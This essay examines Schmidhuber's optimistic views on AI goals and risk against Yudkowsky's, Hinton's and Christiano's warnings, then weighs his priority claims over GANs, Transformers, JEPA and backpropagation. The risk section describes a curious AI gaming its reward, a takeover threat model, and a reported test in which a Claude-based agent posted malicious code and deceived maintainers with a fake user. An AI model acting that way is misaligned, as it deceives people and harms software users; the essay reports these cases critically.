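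In organism.earth's *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber says that AIs that aren't free to set their own goals will never be as smart as those that are. This is plausible for intermediate goals, such as which experiment to try next, but it doesn't follow that the AI must also choose its final goal. A curious learner pursues a reward its designers wrote, and the Gödel machine keeps its original goal unless changing it would serve that goal.

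Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, objected to the reward itself. Schmidhuber had presented it at a conference in 2009 as a good goal for an AI, one that would lead to science and art. In *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), Yudkowsky described a much easier way to earn it. The AI builds a device that encrypts a very regular signal with a secret key, shows the result, which looks like static, and then reveals the key. A description of a million bits suddenly shrinks to a few hundred, and the AI collects a huge reward. It can repeat this for ever with new keys, and no step requires art, science or people. The objection is strong, since curiosity leads to science in humans partly because they can't build such devices for themselves and have many other desires.

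Schmidhuber did not expect anyone to control which goals AIs would have. When the blogger Alexander Kruel asked him about AI risk in 2011, he answered that attempts to make all AIs provably friendly seemed doomed, because once a practical recipe for self-improving AI was public, many users would give their AIs many different goals, some in conflict with human ones. His optimism therefore depends on what AIs with such goals would do.

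### Space, ants and the study of life

Schmidhuber thinks most of these AIs would leave Earth. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in 2015, he pointed out that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and that the asteroid belt has plenty of material for robot factories. Space is hostile to people but suits machines. According to a collection of his remarks on organism.earth, he expects AIs to spread through the solar system and then the galaxy, though the speed of light will make this slow.

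The arithmetic is right, since Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. But an AI built on Earth would need somewhere to put its first factories, and it would find metal, energy and industry here first. Schmidhuber's own work supports this. In 2003 he suggested that a Gödel machine with a lifetime of 100 years might use 10 of them to build faster hardware from the physical resources around it. In 2026 he wrote that full self-improvement will require self-improving hardware as well as software.

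Abundant resources elsewhere would not protect Earth later on either. In 2024 Yudkowsky compared the situation to that of a man with $170 billion, who does not give a stranger $77 just because it is a similarly tiny share of his wealth. Even a slight concern for people would be enough to make an AI spare the planet, since doing so would take so few of its resources, but the AI would still need to have that concern.

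Schmidhuber also argues that beings mainly compete and cooperate with their own kind. In 2015 he said that politicians are interested in other politicians and goats in other goats, so very smart AIs will mostly be interested in one another. Teslarati quotes him as saying that people should worry about beings who resemble them and share their goals, because the result may be cooperation or war. He compared humanity's future position to that of ants. People are far smarter than ants but exterminate only the few that invade their homes.

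The comparison with ants is less comforting than Schmidhuber intends. Ants survive as a group, but builders destroy their nests without a thought whenever a road has to go through. People have also wiped out many species that were never their rivals by clearing the land they lived on. An AI indifferent to people would be dangerous in the same way if it were powerful and needed the same space. People might well also try to switch off an AI, a threat that ants have never posed to people.

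He has another argument for people who think indifference would not protect them enough. In an interview released in early 2025, he said that superintelligent AI scientists would be fascinated by their own origins and would therefore want to protect life. That fascination could last for a while. But by his own formula, a learner stops being curious about something once it has understood it, and a very capable learner might understand human life quickly. Studying something can also harm it, as happens with laboratory animals. An AI might also settle for studying a small population or detailed recordings.

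### Cheap AI and human misuse

Schmidhuber also doubts that a few companies will control AI. In *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2025 or earlier), he predicts that a $500 billion data centre will be worth $50 billion after five years and $5 billion after ten. He says small computers running open-source software will then do what large data centres do now, and everyone will own cheap, powerful AI.

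Cheaper computing helps everyone, including the leader. If a company spends $500 billion on computing and a household spends $5,000, the company has 100 million times as much. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, each gets ten times more for the same money, and the ratio stays the same. The household benefits from having what only large companies had some years earlier, but that may be little use against whatever the company has by then. A leader whose AI also speeds up its research could pull further ahead.

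Schmidhuber takes the danger of people using AI as a weapon more seriously. Even so, he told the *Guardian* in 2023 that he worried much more about nuclear bombs, and that others could use the same AI tools against bad actors. He has repeatedly estimated that about 95% of AI research aims to make human lives longer, healthier and easier.

Defenders can use the same tools in some fields, such as finding and repairing software flaws, but success isn't guaranteed when they have to stop every attack and an attacker needs only one to work. His two predictions also conflict, because if everyone owns powerful AI, people who want to do harm will own it too. Even if the 95% figure is accurate, it describes what researchers intend, and a well-intentioned project could still produce an AI that pursues the wrong goal.

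### Pain and the summit of creation

Schmidhuber claims that AI already feels pain. In his designs, a robot that bumps into an obstacle receives a negative number as punishment and learns to avoid whatever led to it. Pain serves much the same function in animals, and he considers this similarity enough to say that the robot feels pain. His 2003 paper treats consciousness similarly, calling a Gödel machine "self-aware" in the sense that it can inspect and change all of its own behaviour.

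These definitions are clear, and engineers can build machines that meet them. But they describe what pain and self-awareness do, so a critic can agree that the robot meets them and still doubt that it feels anything. A simple program can lower its estimate of an action's value after a bad result, and few people would say that it suffers. But if Schmidhuber is right, people who train robots may already have moral duties towards them.

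He also thinks humans need not remain the summit of creation. On organism.earth he compares the rise of AI to chemistry becoming biology 3.5 billion years ago, and says it will transcend humankind as we know it. He sees people as one stage in a much longer development, and thinks they can be glad to have taken part in it.

### Hinton's and Christiano's warnings

In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, took a far darker view at a lecture series in Toronto. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton said superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed. He compared human supervision of it to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. Christiano saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he put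 the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

Schmidhuber largely agrees with them about control. He said in 2015 that there was probably no lasting way to control systems much smarter than humans that pursue their own goals. They disagree about what happens next. Schmidhuber expects few conflicts because he thinks AIs will have better things to do elsewhere. Hinton answers that being intelligent is very different from wanting what people want, and that training an AI to give answers people like does not ensure that it has the goals they intended.

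Christiano gave the recent example of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, to complete its task. When the people who maintained the code obstructed it, the agent deceived them and used a fake user to argue its case. This was one incident, and far from a takeover. But the agent acted against those people because they were an obstacle, and it did not need to be their rival or take any interest in them to do so. Schmidhuber's argument about ants and goats leaves out this case.

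They also disagree about what to do. Christiano hopes that governments will slow AI development sharply, though he thinks the risk would remain very high even then. Schmidhuber told the *Guardian* in 2023 that nobody could stop AI research internationally, because countries have different goals, and that nobody should, because most of it helps people.

Better evidence about how AIs behave could settle much of the dispute over what will happen, but not whether the outcome would be good. Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AIs are in charge and pursue their own goals, and people can no longer stop them. He thinks many people would probably die, but he would consider a takeover terrible even if everyone lived, because it would end human self-determination. The future Schmidhuber looks forward to, in which AIs fill the galaxy and people live on undisturbed, is also a takeover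 by Christiano's definition.

Schmidhuber blurred this distinction in his 2011 answers to Kruel. Asked in effect which values AIs ought to have, he replied that the survivors would decide in hindsight what was good, since only survivors can promote their values. That may correctly predict whose opinions will prevail, but it gives people living now no reason to share those opinions or to help create the survivors.

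## Who invented what: Schmidhuber's disputes with Goodfellow, LeCun, Hinton and Bengio

Schmidhuber has argued for more than a decade that some of the most famous people in AI get credit for ideas that he or earlier researchers published first. His main opponents are Ian Goodfellow, who introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014; Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Facebook; Hinton; and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who co-wrote the GAN paper.

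People on both sides often conflate three questions: who published first, whether the later researchers knew of the earlier work, and how much credit an idea deserves before anyone has made it work at scale. Schmidhuber often alleges plagiarism, but that normally means knowingly using someone else's work, so an earlier publication date can't prove it. He also wrote in his 2015 *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that anyone who reinvents something and only later learns of the original "must at least make it clear later".

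### GANs and the curious controller

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers $z$ into a picture, $G(z)$. The discriminator looks at a picture and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the picture is real. Goodfellow, Bengio and their colleagues gave the two networks opposite goals for the same quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; E_x[\ln D(x)] + E_z[\ln(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

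If the discriminator gives a fake a 0.1 probability of being real, the fake contributes $\ln 0.9$, about −0.1. If the generator improves and the probability rises to 0.9, the contribution falls to $\ln 0.1$, about −2.3. The discriminator learns to raise the total and the generator to lower it. In Le Random's *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, Goodfellow compares the ideal result to an art critic who can only toss a coin for each picture because they all look real.

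Schmidhuber's curiosity system of 1990 also sets two networks against each other. The controller outputs an action $x$, such as a movement of a robot's arm. The world model outputs a prediction $\hat{y}$ of what the system will observe next. Once the real observation $y$ arrives, the error is

$$e = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2$$

The model learns to make $e$ small, and the controller learns to choose actions that make it large.

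Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity*, described how to turn this system into a GAN. The controller receives only noise as input and takes one action per trial, which is to output a picture. In a fixed share of trials, a real picture from a training set replaces the controller's output. The environment returns 1 if the picture is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. The world model has to predict this value, which makes it a discriminator, and the controller is rewarded when the discriminator predicts wrongly.

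The match is very close but not exact. In Schmidhuber's version, a perfect copy of a training picture counts as real, whereas in a GAN it counts as fake because the right answer depends on where the picture came from. This rarely matters in practice, because generators almost never reproduce a picture exactly. A stronger objection is that somebody had to think of these restrictions. Schmidhuber designed the 1990 system to explore an environment, and treating a collection of photographs as the environment in order to generate new ones was a further idea. Goodfellow may not have been the first to have that idea, since Schmidhuber's paper dates a version without random numbers to 2010.

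His other candidate, predictability minimization, dates from 1991. An encoder turns each picture into a code, which is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. For each number $y_i$, a predictor outputs a guess $P_i$ based on the other numbers in the list. The predictors minimise the following error, summed over all pictures $p$, and the encoder maximises it:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \sum_p (P_i^p - y_i^p)^2$$

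Suppose a code has two numbers, each of which is 1 for half the pictures and 0 for the rest. If the second always equals the first, the predictors' error is zero. If the two are independent, the best guess is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25 every time. The encoder therefore learns to make each number describe a separate feature of the picture.

Goodfellow and his co-authors discussed this method in their paper. They argued that competition alone trains a GAN, whereas in predictability minimization it only keeps a network's units independent while the network does some other task. The evidence favours Schmidhuber on this point. *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (Schmidhuber, 1992) describes some versions with extra goals, but its experiments used the competition alone.

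The GAN paper also made the better argument that predictability minimization compares single numbers, while a GAN's generator produces a whole picture for the opposing network to examine. The older method also turns data into codes, whereas a GAN turns random codes into data. Schmidhuber pointed out that predictability minimization could have generated data too if given a decoder, but acknowledged that, as far as he knew, no paper on it had explicitly mentioned this use.

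The argument became public on 4 December 2016, during Goodfellow's tutorial *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* at the NIPS conference in Barcelona. About an hour in, Schmidhuber raised his earlier work from the audience. Goodfellow did not concede the point. He says he had the idea for GANs during a night out in Montreal about two weeks before the 2014 conference deadline, and Schmidhuber's 2019 paper contains no evidence that Goodfellow took it from the older work.

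The field mostly sided with Goodfellow. MIT Technology Review quoted LeCun as calling GANs "the coolest idea in deep learning in the last 20 years". In *Five Months in Munich*, the newsletter writer akmaier divides the credit, saying that Goodfellow's team put the general contest between a generator and a predictor into a form that other researchers could reproduce and use, but did not invent it. That seems fair, although it understates the step from exploring a world to imitating a dataset.

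### Fast weights and the Transformer

Schmidhuber's claim about Transformers has a firmer mathematical basis. The Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the design behind today's large language models. In its central operation, called attention, the network computes a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$ for each piece of text. The key works like a label on the value. The network compares the current query with every earlier key to determine how much of each value to use.

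In March 1991, Schmidhuber described what he now calls a fast weight programmer, in which one network writes the rapidly changing weights of another. For every input, the first network outputs two lists of numbers and adds their product to the second network's weights. In today's terms, the lists are a key and a value. After several inputs the weights are

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

and applying them to a query gives

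$$Wq = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$$

The right-hand side is the simplest form of attention, which weights each value by how well its key matches the query. For example, with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), values 2 and 5, and query (0.5, 1), the 1991 method first multiplies each value by its key and adds the results to get $W = (2, 5)$, then computes $2 \times 0.5 + 5 \times 1 = 6$. Attention first compares the query with each key, which gives 0.5 and 1, and then computes the same sum. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) sets out the equivalence in full. It holds if the 1991 network stores the sums without squashing them and uses the raw input as the query.

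The 2017 Transformer does something else with the matches. Its softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each match and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one:

$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_i v_i\, e^{k_i \cdot q}}{\sum_i e^{k_i \cdot q}}$$

In the example the weights are about 0.38 and 0.62, and the output is 3.87 instead of 6. Softmax can also concentrate on one item. If the query becomes ten times longer, softmax puts more than 99% of the weight on the second value and returns 4.98, while the simple version returns 60.

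A Transformer keeps every key and value, so its memory grows with the length of the text and its computation grows with the square of that length. The 1991 network stores everything in a matrix of fixed size, which takes less memory and computation but limits how much it can hold. Suppose it stores a third value, 1, under the key (0.6, 0.8). The weights become (2.6, 5.8), and looking up the first key now returns 2.6 instead of 2. With two-number keys, the network can store only two values without interference.

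Schlag and colleagues addressed a related weakness. If the network in the example has to replace the 2 under the first key with 7, simple addition leaves 9. Their version first looks up the old value and adds only the difference, which leaves 7. They reported that this helped in both translation and language modelling.

The equivalence covers linear Transformers, which other researchers derived around 2020 by simplifying the 2017 design, so it does not make the Transformer a 1991 invention. The 2017 paper combined softmax attention with several attention heads per layer, information about word order and a layout that suited graphics chips, and showed that the combination worked on real text. Schlag and colleagues specified "linear" Transformers in their title, but Schmidhuber went further in a June 2026 essay and called the 1991 network the first kind of Transformer.

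Schlag and colleagues trace memories built from such products to the early 1960s and fast weights to 1981. They claim only that Schmidhuber's 1991 network was the first to learn by gradient descent how to program another network's fast weights.

Later researchers could have known of the connection between attention and fast weights, which was in print a year before the Transformer. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), from Schmidhuber's group, credits Jimmy Ba and colleagues, including Hinton, with showing in 2016 that attention without normalisation is equivalent to the fast weights of the 1990s. This does not show that the Transformer's designers had read the 2016 paper or the 1990s work, or used the idea.

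### PMAX and JEPA

LeCun proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in 2022 as a route to machines that understand the physical world. A video model that predicts every pixel of the next frame must spend effort on each leaf of a passing tree. A JEPA predicts only a summary of the frame. As *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) explains, one encoder turns the known data $x$ into a representation $s_x$, and another turns the target $y$ into $s_y$. A predictor $g$ then estimates the target's representation:

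$$\hat{s}_y = g(s_x, z)$$

The extra input $z$ supplies information that helps the prediction, such as the action a robot is about to take. Training reduces the distance between $\hat{s}_y$ and $s_y$. This has an easy but useless solution, called collapse, in which both encoders output the same constant for every input and the prediction is always perfect.

Schmidhuber and Prelinger (1992), in *Discovering Predictable Classifications*, had a very similar plan, which Schmidhuber now calls predictability maximization, or PMAX. Their example was the sentence opening "Henrietta eats". Nobody can predict the next word from it, but it will probably be a kind of food. One network, T1, sees the opening. Another, T2, sees the next word and classifies it. T1 has to predict T2's classification, $y_2$, instead of the word itself. The mismatch is

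$$M = \sum_p \lVert y_1^p - y_2^p \rVert^2$$

where $y_1$ is T1's prediction and $p$ runs over the training examples. T2 minimises $\lambda M + (1-\lambda)D$. The term $D$ penalises it for giving different words the same class, which prevents collapse, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The paper offered several choices for $D$, one of which was predictability minimization.

The experiments were tiny. In one, each network received eight black or white dots from a pair of images and had to detect whether one image was a copy of the other shifted left or right. With 12 hidden units per network, the method succeeded in all ten runs. The task came from Suzanna Becker and Hinton, whose earlier method, IMAX, also trained two networks to produce informative outputs that agreed with each other. Schmidhuber and Prelinger credited IMAX and mainly claimed that their own method needed simpler training.

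In March 2026 Schmidhuber published a note called "Who invented JEPA?". According to DeSegur's *The Eighty-Year Argument*, Schmidhuber claimed that JEPA is "essentially identical" to PMAX, that in a February 1990 report he became the first to call a predictive neural network a "world model", and that LeCun had repeated work from 1990 to 2015 without citing it. He had made much the same complaint within weeks of LeCun's 2022 proposal.

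The clearest difference is JEPA's separate predictor. Schmidhuber and Prelinger considered adding predictor networks but decided they would bring only "unnecessary additional complexity". Schmidhuber could answer that T1 already does both jobs, since its hidden layer encodes the input and its output layer makes the prediction. In *Yann LeCun's JEPA and World Models*, Goltsev (2026) also distinguishes JEPA, which lets the two inputs carry different information, from methods that make two representations identical. The Henrietta example fits JEPA's approach in this respect. But PMAX had nothing like $z$, which matters a great deal for planning because it lets a robot compare the likely results of several actions.

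LeCun replies that world models are older than either man's work. "I did not 'invent' world models, and neither did Juergen," he wrote in April 2026, tracing them to control theorists of the 1950s and 1960s, who used mathematical models of rockets and other machines to plan their movements. In 2022 he named several people who trained neural networks as world models in the late 1980s. Schmidhuber supported part of this account in a 2019 paper, where he wrote that his 1990 method of training a controller through a model generalised earlier work. LeCun's examples answer the broad claim about world models, but not the specific one about PMAX.

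LeCun also replied that the idea was the easy part. He said in ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun* that "flag-planting" is easy, and later wrote that preventing collapse and getting strong results beyond toy problems are what count. In a post reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX*, he joked that he had invented everything because he wrote $f(x)=0$ at school and every theory is a special case of it. The joke is a good answer to some priority claims, but PMAX was much more specific than $f(x)=0$. It had two networks, a prediction in representation space and a defence against collapse, and its inventors tested it.

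The working systems came from LeCun's side. *Self-Supervised Learning From Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Assran, 2023) presented I-JEPA, which predicts representations of several blocks of an image from a single visible block. According to DeSegur, its training took under 72 hours on 16 graphics processors. A version for video followed. An expert reviewer of *Understanding neural circuit principles for representation learning through joint-embedding predictive architectures* credited LeCun's group with showing that the method scales to large world models. No computer in 1992 could have run such an experiment, so the small scale of PMAX is little evidence of the idea's quality, though it does mean that nobody knew whether the idea would work.

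DeSegur found no citation of PMAX in LeCun's proposal or the main JEPA papers that followed. LeCun needn't have got the idea from PMAX, since he co-wrote a paper in 1993 on twin networks that compared signatures by their representations. But he has certainly known of Schmidhuber's claim since 2022, and the later papers could easily have included a sentence acknowledging PMAX.

Czinner, in *The 90-year-old idea behind JEPA models*, would give the credit to neither man. In 1936 the statistician Harold Hotelling published canonical correlation analysis, which looks for what two sets of measurements have in common. Suppose a class takes several reading tests and several arithmetic tests. The method combines each pupil's reading results into one score, $z_x$, and the arithmetic results into another, $z_y$, and chooses the combinations so that the two scores agree as closely as possible. Both scores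 must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then

$$E\left[(z_x - z_y)^2\right] = 2 - 2r$$

where $r$ is the correlation between them. Making the correlation as high as possible is therefore the same as making the gap between the two representations as small as possible, which is also what PMAX and JEPA do. The fixed variance rules out collapse, because a constant score has a variance of 0. A recent JEPA method from LeCun's group encourages nearly the same condition.

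Hotelling's method only adds up weighted measurements, so it could never recognize a cat in a photograph, and it has no separate predictor. The shared formula still weakens any claim to have originated the principle, but it doesn't prove that the later work derived from Hotelling's, because people can reach the same mathematics independently. Schmidhuber and Prelinger did not mention Hotelling in their account of previous work, but it would be unreasonable to call that plagiarism.

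### The Turing, Honda and Nobel prizes

Schmidhuber's complaints about credit concern other people's work as much as his own. He objected that a 2015 survey of deep learning in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton left out Alexey Ivakhnenko, who worked in Soviet Ukraine and in 1965 published, with Valentin Lapa, a way to train networks with several layers. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton later shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Schmidhuber argued in *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning* (2022) that the award credited them with advances that rested on other people's methods, including LSTM.

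Schmidhuber gave a longer history in his *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), which starts with Leibniz's chain rule of 1676 and treats the linear regression of about 1800 as the first neural network. It is a useful guide to neglected papers, but he is a party to many of the disputes it covers. A broad definition can also give an invention a much earlier date, as when he counts linear regression as a neural network.

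The Honda Prize dispute was about backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, which works backwards from an error to find how much each weight contributed to it. The Honda Foundation gave Hinton its 2019 prize. According to Analytics India Magazine, it listed backpropagation among the technologies he had created. Schmidhuber answered with a 6,300-word critique. Synced (2020) reported that it alleged six "false and/or misleading attributions". Schmidhuber credits the method to Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student who published it in his 1970 master's thesis. Linnainmaa was studying how rounding errors build up in a calculation and did not apply the method to neural networks.

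Hinton replied that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He said that several people had found it before his co-author David Rumelhart did so independently, and that he and Rumelhart, not knowing the history, had failed to cite them. He did claim credit for showing in 1986 that the method could make a network learn useful internal representations, which made it popular. He added that he would answer Schmidhuber only this once.

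This is a good answer, because Hinton concedes priority, explains the missing citations and claims credit for something different. Schmidhuber's early papers also make Hinton's ignorance easier to believe. In 1992 Schmidhuber and Prelinger cited four sources for backpropagation networks, including Rumelhart's and LeCun's papers, but not Linnainmaa. The Honda Foundation was still wrong to say that Hinton had created the method. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, Marcus makes a similar point about Paul Werbos, who proposed using backpropagation for neural networks before Rumelhart and Hinton did. Marcus writes that Voltaire made Newton's discoveries famous on the Continent, but they were still Newton's.

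In October 2024 Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" (Science News, *The discovery of tools key to machine learning*, 2024). In March 2025 Schmidhuber called it "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a reply to the announcement of a public discussion (Bradford, *IAIFI Research Panel*, 2025). In a longer version of the charge, which Ciavarella quotes in *Plagiarism in Nobel prize award on Artificial intelligence?*, he accuses the winners of republishing methods by Ivakhnenko and the Japanese researcher Shun-ichi Amari without citing them. Schmidhuber allows that they may at first have done so unknowingly, but says they failed to correct the record in later surveys.

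The charge is weaker for Ivakhnenko than for Amari. As Demming (2024) explains in *The machine learning victories at the 2024 Nobel Prize Awards*, the prize honoured two inventions, Hopfield's network and Hinton's Boltzmann machine. Ivakhnenko's layered networks were neither. Amari, however, had described a network in 1972 that stored patterns much as Hopfield's did ten years later. Hopfield added an energy function, a quantity that falls as the network settles into a stored memory, and this connected the subject to physics. Hinton and his colleagues built on that connection with units that switch on and off at random.

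The committee that awarded the prize could have told this history better. Marcus quotes Steve Hanson, a long-time defender of Hinton, as agreeing that its members "didn't know" the history of neural networks "very well". This criticism is fair, but it is not evidence that Hopfield or Hinton knowingly copied anyone.
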